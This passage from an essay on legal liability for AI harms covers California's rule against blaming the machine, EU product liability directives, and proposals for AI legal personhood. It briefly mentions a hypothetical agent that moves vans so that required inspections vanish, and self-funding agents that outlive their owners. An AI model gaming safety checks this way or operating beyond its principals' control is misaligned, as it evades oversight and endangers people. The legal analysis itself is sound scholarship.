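In the depot version of the van crash, nobody chose or foresaw the trick of moving vans to make their inspections disappear, so Medsker and Virmani go too far when they write that whatever a system seems to decide always follows from objectives and limits that people chose. But California's law doesn't depend on their claim. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The firm in the original van case could not defend itself by saying "the AI cancelled the inspection by itself", but in the depot version it could still argue that no reasonable firm would have seen the danger, and it might win.

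The law also leaves companies free to make the argument they seem to like best, that a nearby human should have been more careful. Tesla blamed the driver, Google said users should have checked the links, and Air Canada said a customer should have read another page. The argument is sometimes right, as it was about McGee, so a legislature can't simply forbid it. But a ban on blaming the machine doesn't help people in a moral crumple zone, and it might give companies another reason to look for a human to blame.

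### Europe's two directives

The European Union has approached the problem through product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Under both, an injured person needs to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

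The revision makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or that the defect caused the harm, courts can presume these if they are likely, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

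Suppose the depot version of the crash happened in Europe with an agent bought in 2027. The cyclist could claim from the agent's maker, and perhaps from the maker of the calendar software, without showing that either had been careless. He might well be compensated even if nobody was morally to blame. But his claim could still fail, because manufacturers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and that defence might cover behaviour the agent learned for itself. The directive also wouldn't normally let him claim from the van firm, which used the agent but didn't make it.

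A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims against firms like that one. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases that depend on somebody's fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later withdrew it formally. Victims who want to sue the user of an AI system must therefore rely on national law, which varies. Medsker and Virmani cite the withdrawal as part of a general retreat from accountability, but the rules on products became stricter.

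### Should an AI be a legal person?

Product liability needs a manufacturer, and the revised directive doesn't cover free, open-source software developed outside any business. If someone built an agent from such software, gave it a bank account and then died, there might be no one left to hold liable. This is one reason lawyers keep returning to the idea that the agent itself could be a legal person, as a company is.

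In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The aim was to compensate victims, and the same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the Parliament overrated what robots could do and was wrong to assume that nobody else could be held liable. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use such robots as shields against liability. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

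Some American states have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and make their owners or developers answer for harm. The argument for such laws is that they prevent people from using an AI's personhood to avoid liability before anyone tries it. But a legislature can't determine by vote whether a system feels anything, and if a system has no owner to hold liable, banning personhood doesn't create one.

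*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. On this view, an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote.

Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. If it then does harm, there is nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and try a claim against the ship itself, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody defends it, the court can have it sold to pay the debt. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

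The comparison is helpful, but it may not support personhood. Lawyers dispute whether a claim against a ship really treats it as a person or is just a way to reach the owner through something valuable. If it is the latter, courts could take an agent's money without making the agent a person. A ship is also easier to deal with, because it sits in a harbour, is worth millions and can't copy itself to another country overnight. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent would need a stable identity and suggest official registration or a cryptographic address, but the owners most likely to register an agent are the ones a court could have found anyway.

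*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes another scheme for sorting hard cases from easy ones. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, borrow it from medieval English law, which distinguished animals by how dangerous they were and whether anyone could be held responsible for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
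|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian, such as a city's chatbot that gives bad advice to businesses | Fox, such as an open-source model that thousands of people copy and change |
| **High risk** | Pit bull, such as a program that ranks emergency patients | Wolf, such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners are responsible for both pomeranians and pit bulls, but the law regulates pit bulls more closely. Among animals without owners, medieval England tolerated foxes but killed wolves. The analogy suggests stopping a dangerous AI agent that has no owner, whereas Leibo and colleagues would give it a legal status so that it could be sued. A court could do both by seizing the agent's money for the victims and then shutting it down.

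Farrar presents the Hugging Face incident as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents look more like escaped pit bulls, because everyone knew whose they were. The owner of the agent in the Medicare portal was also known. Ownerless agents are mainly a problem for the future, and the case for electronic persons is weak wherever someone can find the owner. If self-funding agents become common, the case for some narrow legal status will get stronger. Even then, a court that seized an agent's money would settle who pays without showing that the agent deserved it. Leibo and colleagues might not accept this distinction, because they think communities confer moral as well as legal personhood.

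### Which disputes reach a court

None of these courts had to decide whether a machine was morally responsible. The Florida jurors considered whether Tesla's product was defective, the Canadian tribunal whether an airline had been careful, and the Munich judges whose statement it was. Someone who believes that language models have goals of their own could accept all three decisions, because a company can be liable for what its machine does even if the machine has such goals.

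The cases are also a poor guide to who usually answers for harm. People go to court when they know that something has harmed them, can name a defendant, and can't agree on a settlement. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that many similar claims against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial, and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in this case. If Tesla had accepted, it would have paid about a quarter of what the jury imposed, and no jury would have assigned percentages of fault. Uber's settlement left the operator's prosecution as the best-known legal result of the Tempe crash.

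Small harms go unrecorded for a different reason. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing a sum that many travellers would have written off. Farrar describes a chatbot that New York City offered to local businesses, which told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A waiter whose boss followed that advice might never learn that a chatbot was involved, and so would have no reason to sue the city.

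A fairer sample would start from accidents instead of court judgments. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and a researcher could trace who paid for each one and who lost a job or a licence. Settlements would be the hardest to trace, because the companies that pay them usually insist on secrecy.
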